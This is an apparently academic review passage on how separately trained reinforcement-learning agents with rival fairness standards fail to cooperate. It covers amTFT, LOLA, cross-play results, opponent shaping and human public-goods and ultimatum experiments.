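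An agent that watched its own payoff would at least notice that something was wrong. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built such an agent in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, for games in which players can't see each other's moves. It cooperates only while its average reward stays above a threshold, set between what it earns when both cooperate and what it earns when it alone cooperates. With a little leniency, the threshold in the concert game would be slightly under 4 for player 1 and slightly under 2 for player 2. Both get 0, so both would start defecting almost at once.

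The method requires the defecting policies to form an equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperation. The only equilibrium that is worse for both than either concert has player 1 choosing B two thirds of the time and player 2 choosing B one third of the time, for averages of 4/3 and 2/3. The agents would therefore earn more by punishing each other than by each cooperating by its own standard. They would also keep punishing each other, because those averages never rise back above the thresholds. Peysakhovich and Lerer make the same exchangeability assumption as before, and they do not claim to solve the concert game between agents with rival standards.

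Judging by results is also slow when luck matters. In a version of Pong where the scorer gained 1 and the opponent lost 2, the results-based agent did well. When the opponent instead faced a 10% chance of losing 20, defectors could exploit that agent in games of 1,000 steps, while amTFT, which uses expected gains, still resisted them.

In the 2026 method of Morri and colleagues, the agent also judges the partner by the agent's own losses, without knowing the partner's rewards. The agent estimates the partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's position, and adds the reward it would get there to its own. If we apply this to the concert game and weight the two rewards equally, player 1 scores B at 4 + 4 = 8 and S at 2 + 2 = 4. Player 2 scores B at 1 + 1 = 2 and S at 2 + 2 = 4. Each agent concludes that its own favourite concert is the cooperative one.

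To detect defection, the agent compares the value of the partner's move with the value it would have had if the partner had followed the agent's own cooperative policy. Player 1 would record a shortfall of 4 a round and player 2 a shortfall of 2. Each would punish the other for a fixed number of steps once the accumulated shortfall passed a threshold. But the method requires both players to have the same actions and the same game logic, such as the same ranking of outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The concert game doesn't meet this requirement because the players rank the concerts in opposite orders, and no other bargaining problem meets it either.

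Morri and colleagues found a hint of the difficulty in a game where one player may have to clean a river, without reward, so that apples grow for the other. An agent that always cooperated reached a total of 18 points when paired with a standard learning algorithm, and one that also punished reached 16. The evidence is weak because the error ranges overlap, but they think it suggests that punishment helps less when the main problem is coordination.

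### Punishing a sincere partner

Nobody gains by deviating in the concert game. In other games, a partner may take something that its own standard allows but the agent's standard forbids, and then the debit is positive.

Stastny and colleagues designed their asymmetric coin game so that players can disagree over what counts as cooperation. Two coins appear at a time. The players must step on the first together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the second. Always collecting the shared coin maximises the total reward but benefits one player more. A standard that also values equality therefore lets the other player occasionally take a private coin without retaliation, while an amTFT agent trained to maximise the total makes no such exception.

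For example, suppose player 1's target gives player 2 a payoff of 1 a round, but player 2's own standard allows it, as the worse-off party, to take a coin worth 3 every fifth round. When player 2 takes the coin, player 1 computes a debit of 3 − 1 = 2. Let α be 1.5 and the threshold zero, and suppose each round of punishment reduces player 2's payoff by 1. The punishment must reduce player 2's total payoff by more than 1.5 × 2 = 3, so it lasts four rounds.

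If player 2 keeps to its standard, it now earns 1 in each of four rounds, then 3, then nothing for four rounds, an average of about 0.78 a round. It expected 1.4 under its own standard and would have averaged 1 by following player 1's. A cheat would notice that taking the coin lowers its average reward and stop, but a partner whose policy was fixed in training by another standard will keep taking coins on the same schedule.

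A higher threshold only delays the punishment. With a threshold of 10, player 1 overlooks five coins, but the sixth brings the balance to 12. Because the punishment is meant to cancel the whole balance, player 2 must now lose more than 18 points, which takes nineteen rounds. Player 2 is punished severely for behavior that player 1 had long appeared to accept.

Player 2 may also treat the punishment as a defection. If punishing lowers player 1's own payoff, player 2 computes a negative debit and does nothing. But punishing often raises the punisher's payoff, as defecting does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each punishing move earns the punisher an extra point when the other player is cooperating. The debit is then 1, which calls for two rounds of punishment with the same α and cost per round. Each agent checks for defection only while it is cooperating. In the rounds after player 2 takes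 its coin, the agents cooperate (C) and punish (P) as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | P | P | P | P | C | P | P | C | P | P |
| **Player 2** | C | P | P | C | P | P | C | P | P | C |

Each time one agent returns to cooperation, it sees the other punishing. The two never cooperate in the same round again, even if player 2 takes no more coins.

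As with tit-for-tat, a single slip could start such a feud even between agents with the same standard. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché prevent this with a learning variant of tit-for-tat in which agents announce when they are punishing, so that the partner doesn't punish in return. The announcement would break the cycle in the table, but player 2 would still take its next coin and player 1 would announce another punishment.

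Learning tit-for-tat is an algorithm for agents that keep learning after deployment. The agent sees its partner's moves but not its policy, so it fits two models to those moves. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the agreed welfare function, which in the experiments is the summed reward. The other does not make this assumption. If the second model fits clearly better, the agent concludes that the partner is defecting and punishes it for one episode.

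This test is stricter than amTFT's in one respect, because a partner can fail it without gaining anything. Clifton and Riché had to make their agent treat moves of nearly equal value as equal in the Coin Game, since otherwise a partner's choice between equally short paths could look like defection. An egalitarian partner at the Stravinsky concert would also fail, since its moves don't fit a model of someone learning to maximise the sum. The test has no third hypothesis for a partner learning to maximise some other reasonable objective.

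The authors say that principals should ideally coordinate on a welfare function before deployment. A shared welfare function can still allow several policies. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft by Clifton and Riché, adds a term to the training objective that steers the agents to one of them.

### When neither side forgives

The punishments described so far end after a set number of rounds. In their earlier draft, Clifton and Riché point out that a "grim trigger", which never stops punishing after a defection, would also sustain cooperation, but they chose limited punishments because these are more forgiving. Stastny and colleagues prove what can happen when punishments are not limited.

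Their Proposition 1 concerns a repeated asymmetric bargaining problem with two welfare functions, and it makes these assumptions:

- The same game is played every round, with nothing carried over except the players' memories.
- Each welfare function is maximised by a pair of policies that is an equilibrium and involves no randomising.
- Combining one player's half of the first pair with the other player's half of the second leaves both worse off than they could have been.
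- Each player does better under its preferred standard than it could against a partner bent on minimising its payoff.

Under these conditions, some policies that maximise the two welfare functions will, when paired with each other, eventually leave each player with no more than it could get against such a hostile partner.

The proof constructs the policies by adding a rule to each welfare-maximising policy. If the partner ever departs from the plan, the agent switches permanently to the move that minimises the partner's best possible payoff. Two agents with the same plan never trigger the rule, so the modified policies are still optimal by their own standards. Agents with different plans can't both get the payoffs their plans would give them. Eventually one makes a move that the other's plan doesn't allow, and the other begins to punish it. The punished agent's payoff then falls below what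 its own plan would give it, which can only happen if the punisher is departing from that plan, so the punished agent permanently switches to punishing too.

In the concert game, player 1 punishes player 2 by choosing B, which limits player 2's payoff to 1, compared with 2 if player 1 chose S. Player 2 punishes player 1 by choosing S, which limits player 1's payoff to 2, compared with 4 if player 2 chose B. When both punish, the outcome is (B, S) and both get 0. Either player could do better by giving in, but each is committed to punishing the other.

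A utilitarian player 1 and an egalitarian player 2 were already making their punishing moves, so an observer couldn't distinguish this permanent mutual punishment from the amTFT deadlock, in which neither agent had detected a defection. If the players' standards are exchanged, they start at (S, B). Each sees the other deviate and switches to its punishing move, so they move to (B, S) and continue to choose different concerts.

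The proposition shows that such policies exist, not that training will produce them. But it does imply that a principal can't make an agent safe to pair with unfamiliar agents just by making it optimal for a reasonable welfare function, because an unforgiving agent is as optimal as a forgiving one until it meets a partner with another standard.

Better-designed policies could recover some of the loss, but the equilibrium requirement limits how much. Suppose player 1 brings its policy for B to a partner with a policy for S. If player 1 could average more than 2 this way, it would gain by deviating from the arrangement in which both go to S, so that arrangement wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't average more than 1. The players would average exactly these amounts if they met at B on a third of the nights, met at S on another third, and missed each other on the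 rest. Stastny and colleagues note that the limit holds even if the agents can send each other messages. An agent built to do better than this against a range of partners can't remain in equilibrium, which leaves it open to exploitation.

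## Experiments with separately trained reinforcement learning agents

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained many agents and paired those from different training runs to test whether training produces incompatible policies. Their experiments are still the most direct evidence on how agents with different standards of cooperation treat each other.

### Four games and two learning methods

Two of the four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, the repeated asymmetric concert game and an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, have several, which favour different players.

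One learning method was amTFT(w), the reciprocal algorithm with a welfare function w chosen by its developer. Stastny and colleagues gave it either the utilitarian sum or an *inequity-averse* function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards:

w = V₁ + V₂ − β × (average gap between the players' running rewards)

A running reward is a total in which older rewards count for less. If we ignore that smoothing, the gap in the concert game is 3 at B and 0 at S. The function gives B a score of 5 − 3β and S a score of 4, so S scores higher when β exceeds one third. Stastny and colleagues say in their working draft that they picked these two functions largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly.

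The other method was LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner improves its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner predicts how its partner will learn from their interaction, and adjusts its own policy so that the partner's next learning step benefits the LOLA learner. Player 1's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here θ₁ is the parameters of player 1's policy, δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to each player's parameters. The term δ∇₁V₁ is ordinary learning, and the remaining term shapes player 2's learning. In that term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's parameters affect player 2's next learning step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 gains from a change in player 2's parameters. Each LOLA agent maximises its own reward, without a welfare function, and any standard of cooperation emerges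 during training.

After training, Stastny and colleagues compared self-play with two kinds of cross-play, one between agents with the same standard and one between agents with different standards. They sorted the LOLA agents by the welfare function that their self-play results came closest to maximising.

Raw payoffs are hard to compare across games, and judging every pair by one welfare function would take sides in the disagreement. The experimenters therefore judged each pair by whichever function gave it the higher score:

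NormalizedScore(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [max over π′ of w(π′) − w(π_d)]

W is the set of welfare functions in the experiment, π is the pair of policies, and π_d is the outcome when cooperation fails. A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible under at least one welfare function in W, and 0 if it does no better than π_d under any of them.

In the concert game, for example, with the utilitarian sum and the smaller payoff as the two standards, taking turns gives (3, 1.5). This is 90% of the largest sum and 75% of the largest minimum, so it scores 0.9, the higher of the two. If each player instead tosses a private coin every night, they average (1.5, 0.75) and score 0.45, so a score near one half in this game is what chance would produce.

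### Results in the concert game

The working draft gives average payoffs over 40 training runs.

| Method and pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
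| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row show the familiar deadlock between agents with rival standards. In the rows above it, utilitarian agents that had never met still attended B together in about 97% of rounds, so nearly all of the loss came from the difference in standards rather than from separate training.

The LOLA agents did badly with partners from other training runs, even though nobody had given them different standards. Their payoffs imply that partners from the same run attended the same concert in about 90% of rounds, and partners from different runs in about 45%, slightly less often than if each had tossed a private coin. The average payoffs between runs were also very close to the 4/3 and 2/3 that the players could secure by randomising and ignoring each other, so having learned to cooperate brought roughly no benefit with an unfamiliar partner.

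These LOLA policies depended only on the previous round, so they had three possible efficient patterns: always B, always S, or alternating. Different runs settled on different patterns, and the three match the choices of the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules. Stastny and colleagues suggest that if the agents had learned to punish departures from their own pattern, as tit-for-tat does, agents from different runs would punish each other.

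Strictly speaking, this is an equilibrium selection problem rather than normative disagreement, because no principal chose a welfare function. That may make it more worrying, because a developer who trains the same algorithm twice could deploy two agents with incompatible standards without having chosen either standard.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the LOLA agents cooperated with partners from other training runs, and they typically did so in the ordinary Coin Game too. In the two asymmetric games, however, Stastny and colleagues found that such pairings led to a mild loss when both agents had the same standard of cooperation and a severe loss when their standards differed.

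### One harmful pairing and one harmless one

In the asymmetric Coin Game, utilitarian agents aim to collect only the shared coins, which favour one player, while inequity-averse agents let the other player sometimes take a private coin. The amTFT agents had the following normalised scores in cross-play.

| | Column agent utilitarian | Column agent inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
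| **Row agent inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Cooperation nearly disappears in one of the two mixed pairings, while the other does better than a pairing of two utilitarians, so their average of 0.52 represents neither pairing well.

Stastny and colleagues do not label the rows and columns by player, so the explanation relies partly on inference. If the row agent is the player whom the shared coins favour, then in the 0.12 pairing this player is utilitarian and punishes its inequity-averse partner for taking private coins.

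In the 0.92 pairing, the favoured player is inequity-averse and would tolerate its partner taking some private coins, but the partner is utilitarian and takes none. The partner earns less than the favoured player's standard allows, so the debit is negative, no punishment follows, and both agents keep collecting shared coins. If the row agent were the disadvantaged player, the scores would be hard to explain, because the 0.12 pairing would be the one in which neither agent claims more than the other allows.

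On this reading, a difference in standards is harmful when each agent's standard favours its own side, and nearly harmless when each favours the other side. In the concert game, the difference is harmful either way, because two generous players still go to different concerts. In the Coin Game, by contrast, a player can give up a private coin without its partner having to do anything differently.

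Which agent holds which standard matters in practice because developers don't choose standards at random. If the developer of the favoured agent finds total welfare persuasive and the other developer finds equality persuasive, they will produce the 0.12 pairing. An evaluation that tested only the reverse pairing would miss the problem.

### Limits of the 2021 experiments

The agents knew each other's rewards in full. Exact LOLA needs this information during training, and amTFT needs it during play as well. Agents from different companies would usually have to estimate their partners' rewards, and a wrong estimate could make a cooperative move look like a profitable defection.

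The amTFT experiments used only two welfare functions, neither of which was the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In the concert game, the two functions select opposite ends of the frontier. Principals with closer standards might lose less, provided their agents can coordinate on a mixture.

In the concert game, utilitarian training sometimes produced agents that went to S in self-play, and the experimenters left these agents out of the results. This keeps the comparison between standards clean, but it makes utilitarian agents look more compatible with each other than they would be if every run were kept. The experimenters don't report how often this happened. If it happened in one run in ten, 18% of random pairings between agents with utilitarian training would match an agent that goes to B with one that goes to S.

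The experimenters also discarded the LOLA runs in the asymmetric Coin Game in which neither agent learned to collect any coins. Most of the remaining runs were close to egalitarian, and they labelled those slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for comparison. Pairing agents from the two groups caused little extra failure, but these agents barely disagreed, so the result isn't evidence that LOLA agents can overcome a disagreement.

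The amTFT agents also used a cruder debit than the original algorithm. Simulating many future steps made the estimates noisy and led to false detections of defection, so Stastny and colleagues compared only the immediate rewards of the actual move and the cooperative move. This comparison doesn't show whether a coin taken now would have been collected a moment later anyway. The cruder debit probably doesn't explain the score of 0.12, because pairs that shared a standard used the same debit and scored 0.82 and 0.95.

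### Agents trained for different kinds of fairness

More recent work gives agents a wider choice of standards. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) made the Coin Game unfair by colouring 15 of every 16 coins green on average. Under the usual rewards, each time the green player leaves a green coin to the red player, green ends up 3 points worse off (the 1 it forgoes and the penalty of 2) and red gains 1. If the players collect every coin, the best outcome per 16 coins differs greatly between the welfare functions.

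| Standard | Green coins left to red | Green's points | Red's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Largest product | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Equal points | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Equality reduces the total by almost half here, so two reasonable principals could easily disagree about whether it is worth the loss. A reciprocal agent trained to maximise the total would also record a debit of 1 each time a red partner took a green coin.

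Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, computes one policy update to improve each agent's own reward and another to improve the group's average. When the two conflict, the agent uses the update for whichever reward is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. The players' returns became nearly identical, with a Gini coefficient of 0.010, where 0 means perfect equality. Training on the group's reward gave 0.474, close to the 0.5 that would result if one of the two players got everything. Agents trained only on their own rewards had equally unequal returns, but in red's favour.

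These results show that the choice of training method can move agents from one end of the frontier to the other. They don't show what happens when agents trained with different methods are paired, because both players in each run used the same method.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) make the standard of cooperation adjustable in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they train agents to maximise the sum of V^(1−α)/(1−α) over all players. Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian sum, the limit at 1 gives the Nash product with a disagreement payoff of zero, and at very large values only the worst-off player's payoff matters.

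In the concert game, this objective selects B in every round if α is at most 0.5, in half the rounds if α is 1, and in about a quarter if α is 2. A small disagreement between developers would do little damage, unlike with a weighted sum. If one developer sets α at 1 and the other at 1.1, their targets are B in 50% and about 45% of rounds. Agents that could see the same public random number would then choose differently in only about 5% of rounds. These experiments don't test this, because all of the agents maximise the same objective with the same α.

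*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithmic version, known as proportional fairness, and lets each agent give its partner's payoff less weight than its own. Developers who follow the same method can then disagree. Suppose two developers apply it to the concert game, each giving the partner's log payoff a weight of 0.8. Player 1's objective is highest with B in two thirds of rounds, and player 2's with B in one third. Their targets coincide only if each counts the other's payoff fully. The paper's experiments compare proportional fairness with the utilitarian objective across training runs, but do not pair agents trained on different objectives.

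### Learning to take turns

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give an even split between the concerts. Agents without a shared coin to flip can reach that split only by taking turns, which learning agents can find difficult even when nobody has given them different standards.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which several agents compete for one jar of honey. An agent that reaches it alone gets the full reward. If some but not all arrive together, each of them gets a small fixed share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The best arrangement is for the agents to take turns reaching the jar alone.

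The researchers trained simple Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action from experience. The agents often scored above 0.9 for fairness based on average rewards, but they did worse than agents acting at random on all six of the researchers' measures of turn-taking. On the measure with the largest gap, the shortfall grew from 20% with two agents to 92% with ten. Agents that could remember earlier episodes did worst in groups of five, where they fell 76% short, compared with 10% in groups of ten.

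Averages don't show this disagreement because they ignore order. If player A gets the honey four times in a row and player B gets it the next four times, the totals are the same as under strict alternation. But a reciprocal agent that expected strict alternation would see the wrong player get the honey in four of the eight rounds, and might punish a partner that was taking only its fair share.

All the agents used the same learning rule, so the failure doesn't come from rival standards of cooperation. The researchers chose simple learners as a diagnostic baseline, and more capable agents might do better. Still, two principals who agree on an even split can't assume that training will teach their agents to carry it out.

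### Later tests with unfamiliar partners

Later tournaments and benchmarks pair agents that never trained together, but the ones described here do not give the partners different welfare functions.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of tests for learning agents, includes a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game with unfamiliar partners. Some partners stubbornly choose one concert, some imperfectly copy the agent's choices, and some take turns. An agent that prefers Stravinsky has to recognise when a partner is stubbornly choosing Bach and give in, but it can keep choosing Stravinsky with a partner that copies it. This comes close to a test of rival standards, since turn-taking and stubborn partners follow different conventions. But the partners are fixed and were not trained to pursue a welfare function, so the scenarios mainly measure how well one side adapts.

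Researchers have also paired agents that use different methods to shape a partner's learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports cross-play in a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma between SHAPER and M-FOS, which both use memory to adapt during play. SHAPER averaged about 16.5 points an episode against SHAPER, and M-FOS about 16.3 against M-FOS. When they played each other, they averaged only 7.3 and 5.1. Cross-play can therefore fail even in a game with one obvious way to cooperate, if the agents' methods of influencing each other are incompatible.

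A similar failure occurred in a bargaining problem in a larger tournament. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several shaping methods with their own, DUOS, which learns the rule an agent uses to update its policy. One of their games was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0.

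SHAPER and M-FOS kept driving straight. DUOS, which had trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, didn't yield, so these pairings mostly ended in crashes. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS had learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against simple learners. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces a failure of LOLA to a similar assumption. Each learner presses ahead because it expects the other to respond.

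The crashes resemble Schelling's two bargainers who commit to incompatible prices, but they are not cases of normative disagreement. Both drivers swerving gives a larger and more equal total than either outcome in which only one swerves, so an agent that insists on 4 points can't justify this by any of the four standard welfare functions. Chicken is also symmetric, as are the tournament's other games in which both players can gain by cooperating.

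The tournament relaxes one assumption of the 2021 experiments, because DUOS never sees its partner's rewards or policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS agents from different training runs learned to cooperate much as identical copies did. This fits the earlier finding that separately trained agents can still cooperate when the cooperative outcome is obvious. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends shaping to language models, but its main results come from pairs that trained together.

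A partner that is still learning may be easier to cooperate with than one with a fixed standard. Morri and colleagues froze one of their reciprocal agents after training and paired it with standard learners that would otherwise have ended up defecting. The learners came to cooperate, since they had no standard of their own and could adapt to the frozen agent's. Two frozen agents with different standards cannot adapt to each other in this way.

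Training methods can also make separate runs more alike. *COLA* (2022), a successor to LOLA, tends to reach similar solutions from one run to the next, although several are possible in theory. This could reduce accidental differences between developers who both use COLA, but it wouldn't help if they had deliberately chosen different welfare functions.

Another approach is to train agents with varied partners. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) trained groups whose members cared about one another's rewards to different degrees. Across several games, these agents learned more general policies than agents from uniform groups. Although the members of a mixed group hold different standards, they learn together and can adjust to one another before testing, unlike agents from separate developers.

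## Laboratory and field evidence on people with rival fairness standards

Economists and sociologists have often had people with different ideas of fairness play the same game. Because people can change their behavior as they play, these experiments test whether a group can overcome a disagreement by adjusting to it, which the 2021 experiments could not do.

### The public goods game with punishment

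Most of these experiments use the public goods game, a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a shared account. Player i then earns

πᵢ = yᵢ − cᵢ + αᵢ × (the sum of everyone's contributions),

where yᵢ is the player's starting points, cᵢ is the contribution and αᵢ is the player's return on each point in the account. With three players, 20 points each and a return of 0.5, a contributed point costs the contributor half a point and raises the group's total by half a point. All three earn 30 if they contribute everything and 20 if they contribute nothing. In a single round, each does best by contributing nothing.

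In the version with punishment, the players then see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce each other's earnings, typically spending one point to take away three. This lets them enforce a standard, but they still have to agree on one.

That is easy when the players are alike, because full contributions maximise total earnings and divide them equally. If one of the three has a return of 0.75, full contributions pay this player 45 and the others 30 each. For all three to earn the same, the high-return player must contribute twice as much as each of the others, so equal contributions and equal earnings become rival standards.

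### Rules that people endorse and rules that they enforce

In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students who were not playing how much each group member should contribute. When all members were alike, 59% said that everyone should contribute everything, but only 31% said so when one member had a higher return.

The researchers then asked what the others should do if one member held back. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule. Answers that matched two rules are listed under equal contributions.

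| Group | Equal contributions | Proportional to endowment | Proportional to return | Equal earnings | Full contributions | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 74 | – | – | – | 13 | 13 |
| One richer, same contribution limit | 32 | 24 | – | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| One richer, higher contribution limit | 12 | 36 | – | 26 | 2 | 24 |
| One with a higher return | 16 | – | 24 | 29 | 0 | 31 |

These respondents had nothing to gain from any answer and were instructed to think as neutral arbitrators. They still disagreed when the members differed, so rival standards can arise without self-interest.

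Another 210 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group, whatever people considered fair. With punishment they held steady, and 17 of the 43 groups contributed everything in at least half the rounds.

For the remaining groups, Reuben and Riedl inferred which rule each player was enforcing. They assumed that player i punishes player j according to how (1 − μ)cⱼ compares with μcᵢ, and chose the μ that best fitted the punishments. A value of 1/2 means that i expects j to contribute as much as i does, and 2/3 means that i expects twice as much.

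Unequal wealth caused little disagreement over what each member owed. When the richer member could contribute 40 points and the others 20, the poorer members punished as if the richer one owed about twice as much as they did (μ = 0.69), and the richer members punished as if the poorer ones owed about half as much (μ = 0.36). When everyone could contribute at most 20, both richer and poorer members enforced equal contributions, although this left the richer member better off.

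When returns were unequal, high-return and low-return players enforced different rules. High-return players punished as if everyone should contribute the same, which leaves them with the most. Low-return players punished as if the high-return player should contribute double, which equalises earnings. The estimate for low-return players is shaky, because it moves towards equal contributions when the analysis includes the groups that reached full contributions. Punishment raised low-return players' contributions by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 12 in groups of identical players.

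The conflict might have been sharper in another game. If the two low-return players contribute equal amounts, each earns 20 points plus half of the high-return player's contribution, regardless of what those equal amounts are. When everyone contributes fully, the low-return players each earn 30 points, which is also the most anyone can earn under the equal-earnings rule. Compared with full contributions, that rule therefore lowers the high-return player's earnings by 15 points without raising the others'.

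### Feuds and accommodation

Players in that experiment couldn't see who had punished them, so they had no clear target for revenge. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) let players punish those who had punished them. When group members gained different amounts from the shared account, punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a series of retaliations than when all members gained equally.

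The threat of a feud sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled the whole gain. These groups would have looked successful if only contributions had been measured. According to *Equality Concerns and the Limits of Self-Governance in Heterogeneous Populations* (Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval, 2015), the high-return players in the feuding experiment had tried to enforce efficiency, while the low-return players had tried to enforce equality.

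Otten, Buskens and colleagues found much more accommodation in *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents* (2021). Before playing, 192 people in Utrecht said what each member of a group with unequal returns ought to contribute. Their answers split fairly evenly among equal contributions, equal earnings and compromises between the two. After ten rounds in groups of three, each group exchanged one low-return member for a newcomer from another group. The newcomer shared the two incumbents' view in one condition and held a different view in the other.

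Over the next ten rounds, groups with a dissenting newcomer contributed 69% of their points, and the other groups contributed 75%. The gap was in the direction the researchers had predicted but was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Groups that had contributed little before the exchange improved only if the newcomer agreed with the incumbents.

Cooperation survived mainly because the newcomers gave in. They contributed according to their own view of fairness in their first round and followed the incumbents' view from the second round on, while the incumbents never changed theirs. Newcomers who contributed a quarter of their points or less received about twice as much punishment as incumbents who did the same (1.58 points against 0.76). The newcomers complied without changing their minds about what was fair. Members of the disagreeing groups also identified less with their group.

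Winter and Zhang found a similar imbalance outside the laboratory, in a 2018 field experiment in Germany. Otten and colleagues report that natives enforced an anti-littering rule on immigrants considerably more than immigrants enforced it on natives.

The Utrecht players, like Reuben and Riedl's, couldn't see who had punished them, which probably explains much of the contrast with the feuds. It was also obvious which of them should yield. When two strangers meet, neither is the incumbent, so even if both are willing to yield, it isn't clear which of them should.

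### When two fair claims exceed the total

Disagreement can also prevent a deal in a single exchange. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, had the players earn the money first, so that they could disagree about whether effort should affect the split.

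Researchers emailed 92 Leipzig students a long article about the Palace of Westminster and quizzed them on it five days later. Each correct answer added one euro to a pot that the student shared with a partner. An equality norm splits the pot in half, while an equity norm gives each partner the amount they contributed.

In the researchers' model, a player who receives a share x and believes that N is fair gets a utility of

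U = x − k × max(N − x, 0),

where k measures how strongly the player cares about the norm. A rejected offer gives zero, so the smallest share worth accepting is kN/(1 + k). A deal is possible only if the two players' minimum shares add up to no more than the pie.

Suppose the pie is 20 euros, of which the proposer earned 4 and the responder 16. The proposer believes in equality and thinks each should get 10, while the responder believes in equity and expects 16. If k is 3 for both, their minimums are 7.50 and 12, so a deal is possible. If k is 4, the minimums are 8 and 12.80, and no offer satisfies both. If the proposer had earned the 16 euros instead, the same beliefs would have led them to claim 10 and 4, leaving 6 euros unclaimed.

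Players who share a norm make claims that add up to exactly the whole pie, so a deal exists however strongly they feel. Players with different norms may have trouble reaching a deal only when each player's norm favours that player. The two mixed pairings in the asymmetric Coin Game seem to have followed the same pattern.

Each student decided what to offer and what to accept for every amount a partner might have earned. This let the researchers classify students by their whole pattern of choices.

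| Type | As proposer | As responder |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 50 | 48 |
| Equity | 36 | 23 |
| Egoist (offers or accepts very little) | 3 | 18 |
| Switches to whichever norm pays more | 3 | 3 |

The researchers then matched these decisions across all possible pairs of equality and equity players. Responders rejected 39% of offers from proposers with a different norm and 32% of offers from proposers with the same norm. The difference came from equality proposers, whose offers were rejected by 44% of equity responders and 31% of equality responders. The responder's norm made no difference to how often equity proposers' offers were rejected.

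Rival norms made rejection more likely, but about a third of the offers would have been rejected anyway, because proposers had to guess how firmly a responder would insist on a shared norm, and many offered too little. The difference in effort mattered more. The estimated chance of rejection rose from about 25% when the partners had earned similar amounts to 55% when one had earned nearly everything.

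### What talking achieves

Gangadharan and colleagues let some groups discuss their differences, which neither the ultimatum players nor the newcomers could do. The 246 students, recruited in Lyon, played 20 rounds of the public goods game in groups of six, with 20 units per player. In the unequal groups, three members had a return of 0.4 and three had 0.2, depending on how well they had done in an earlier task. Some groups could chat for a few minutes before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16. Everyone could reward others after each round, at a cost of 0.5 for each 1.5 the recipient gained, but nobody could punish.

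The return rates create a bargaining problem. The high-return players contribute all 20 units in every efficient outcome, and the low-return players are better off the less they contribute. If we ignore rewards and take 20 units each as the disagreement point, the four welfare functions select different contributions from the low-return players. The table compares these contributions with the rules that the 17 unequal groups with chat settled on.

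| Low-return contribution | High-return earnings | Low-return earnings | Rule | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 | 24 | Utilitarian | 4 |
| 15 | 42 | 26 | Compromise | 2 |
| 13.3 | 40 | 26.7 | Nash | 0 |
| 11.25 | 37.5 | 27.5 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0 |
| 10 | 36 | 28 | Proportional to returns | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | Egalitarian | 6 |
| 0 | 24 | 32 | None of these | 1 |

Only one group failed to keep an agreement going. Talking therefore sustained agreements, which punishment had not done in the feuding experiment, even though nothing bound the players to what they had said. Rewards alone can't explain the result, because groups with rewards but no chat contributed little. Chat doubled average contributions in unequal groups, from 7 to 14 units, and raised them from about 5 to nearly 20 in groups of identical players.

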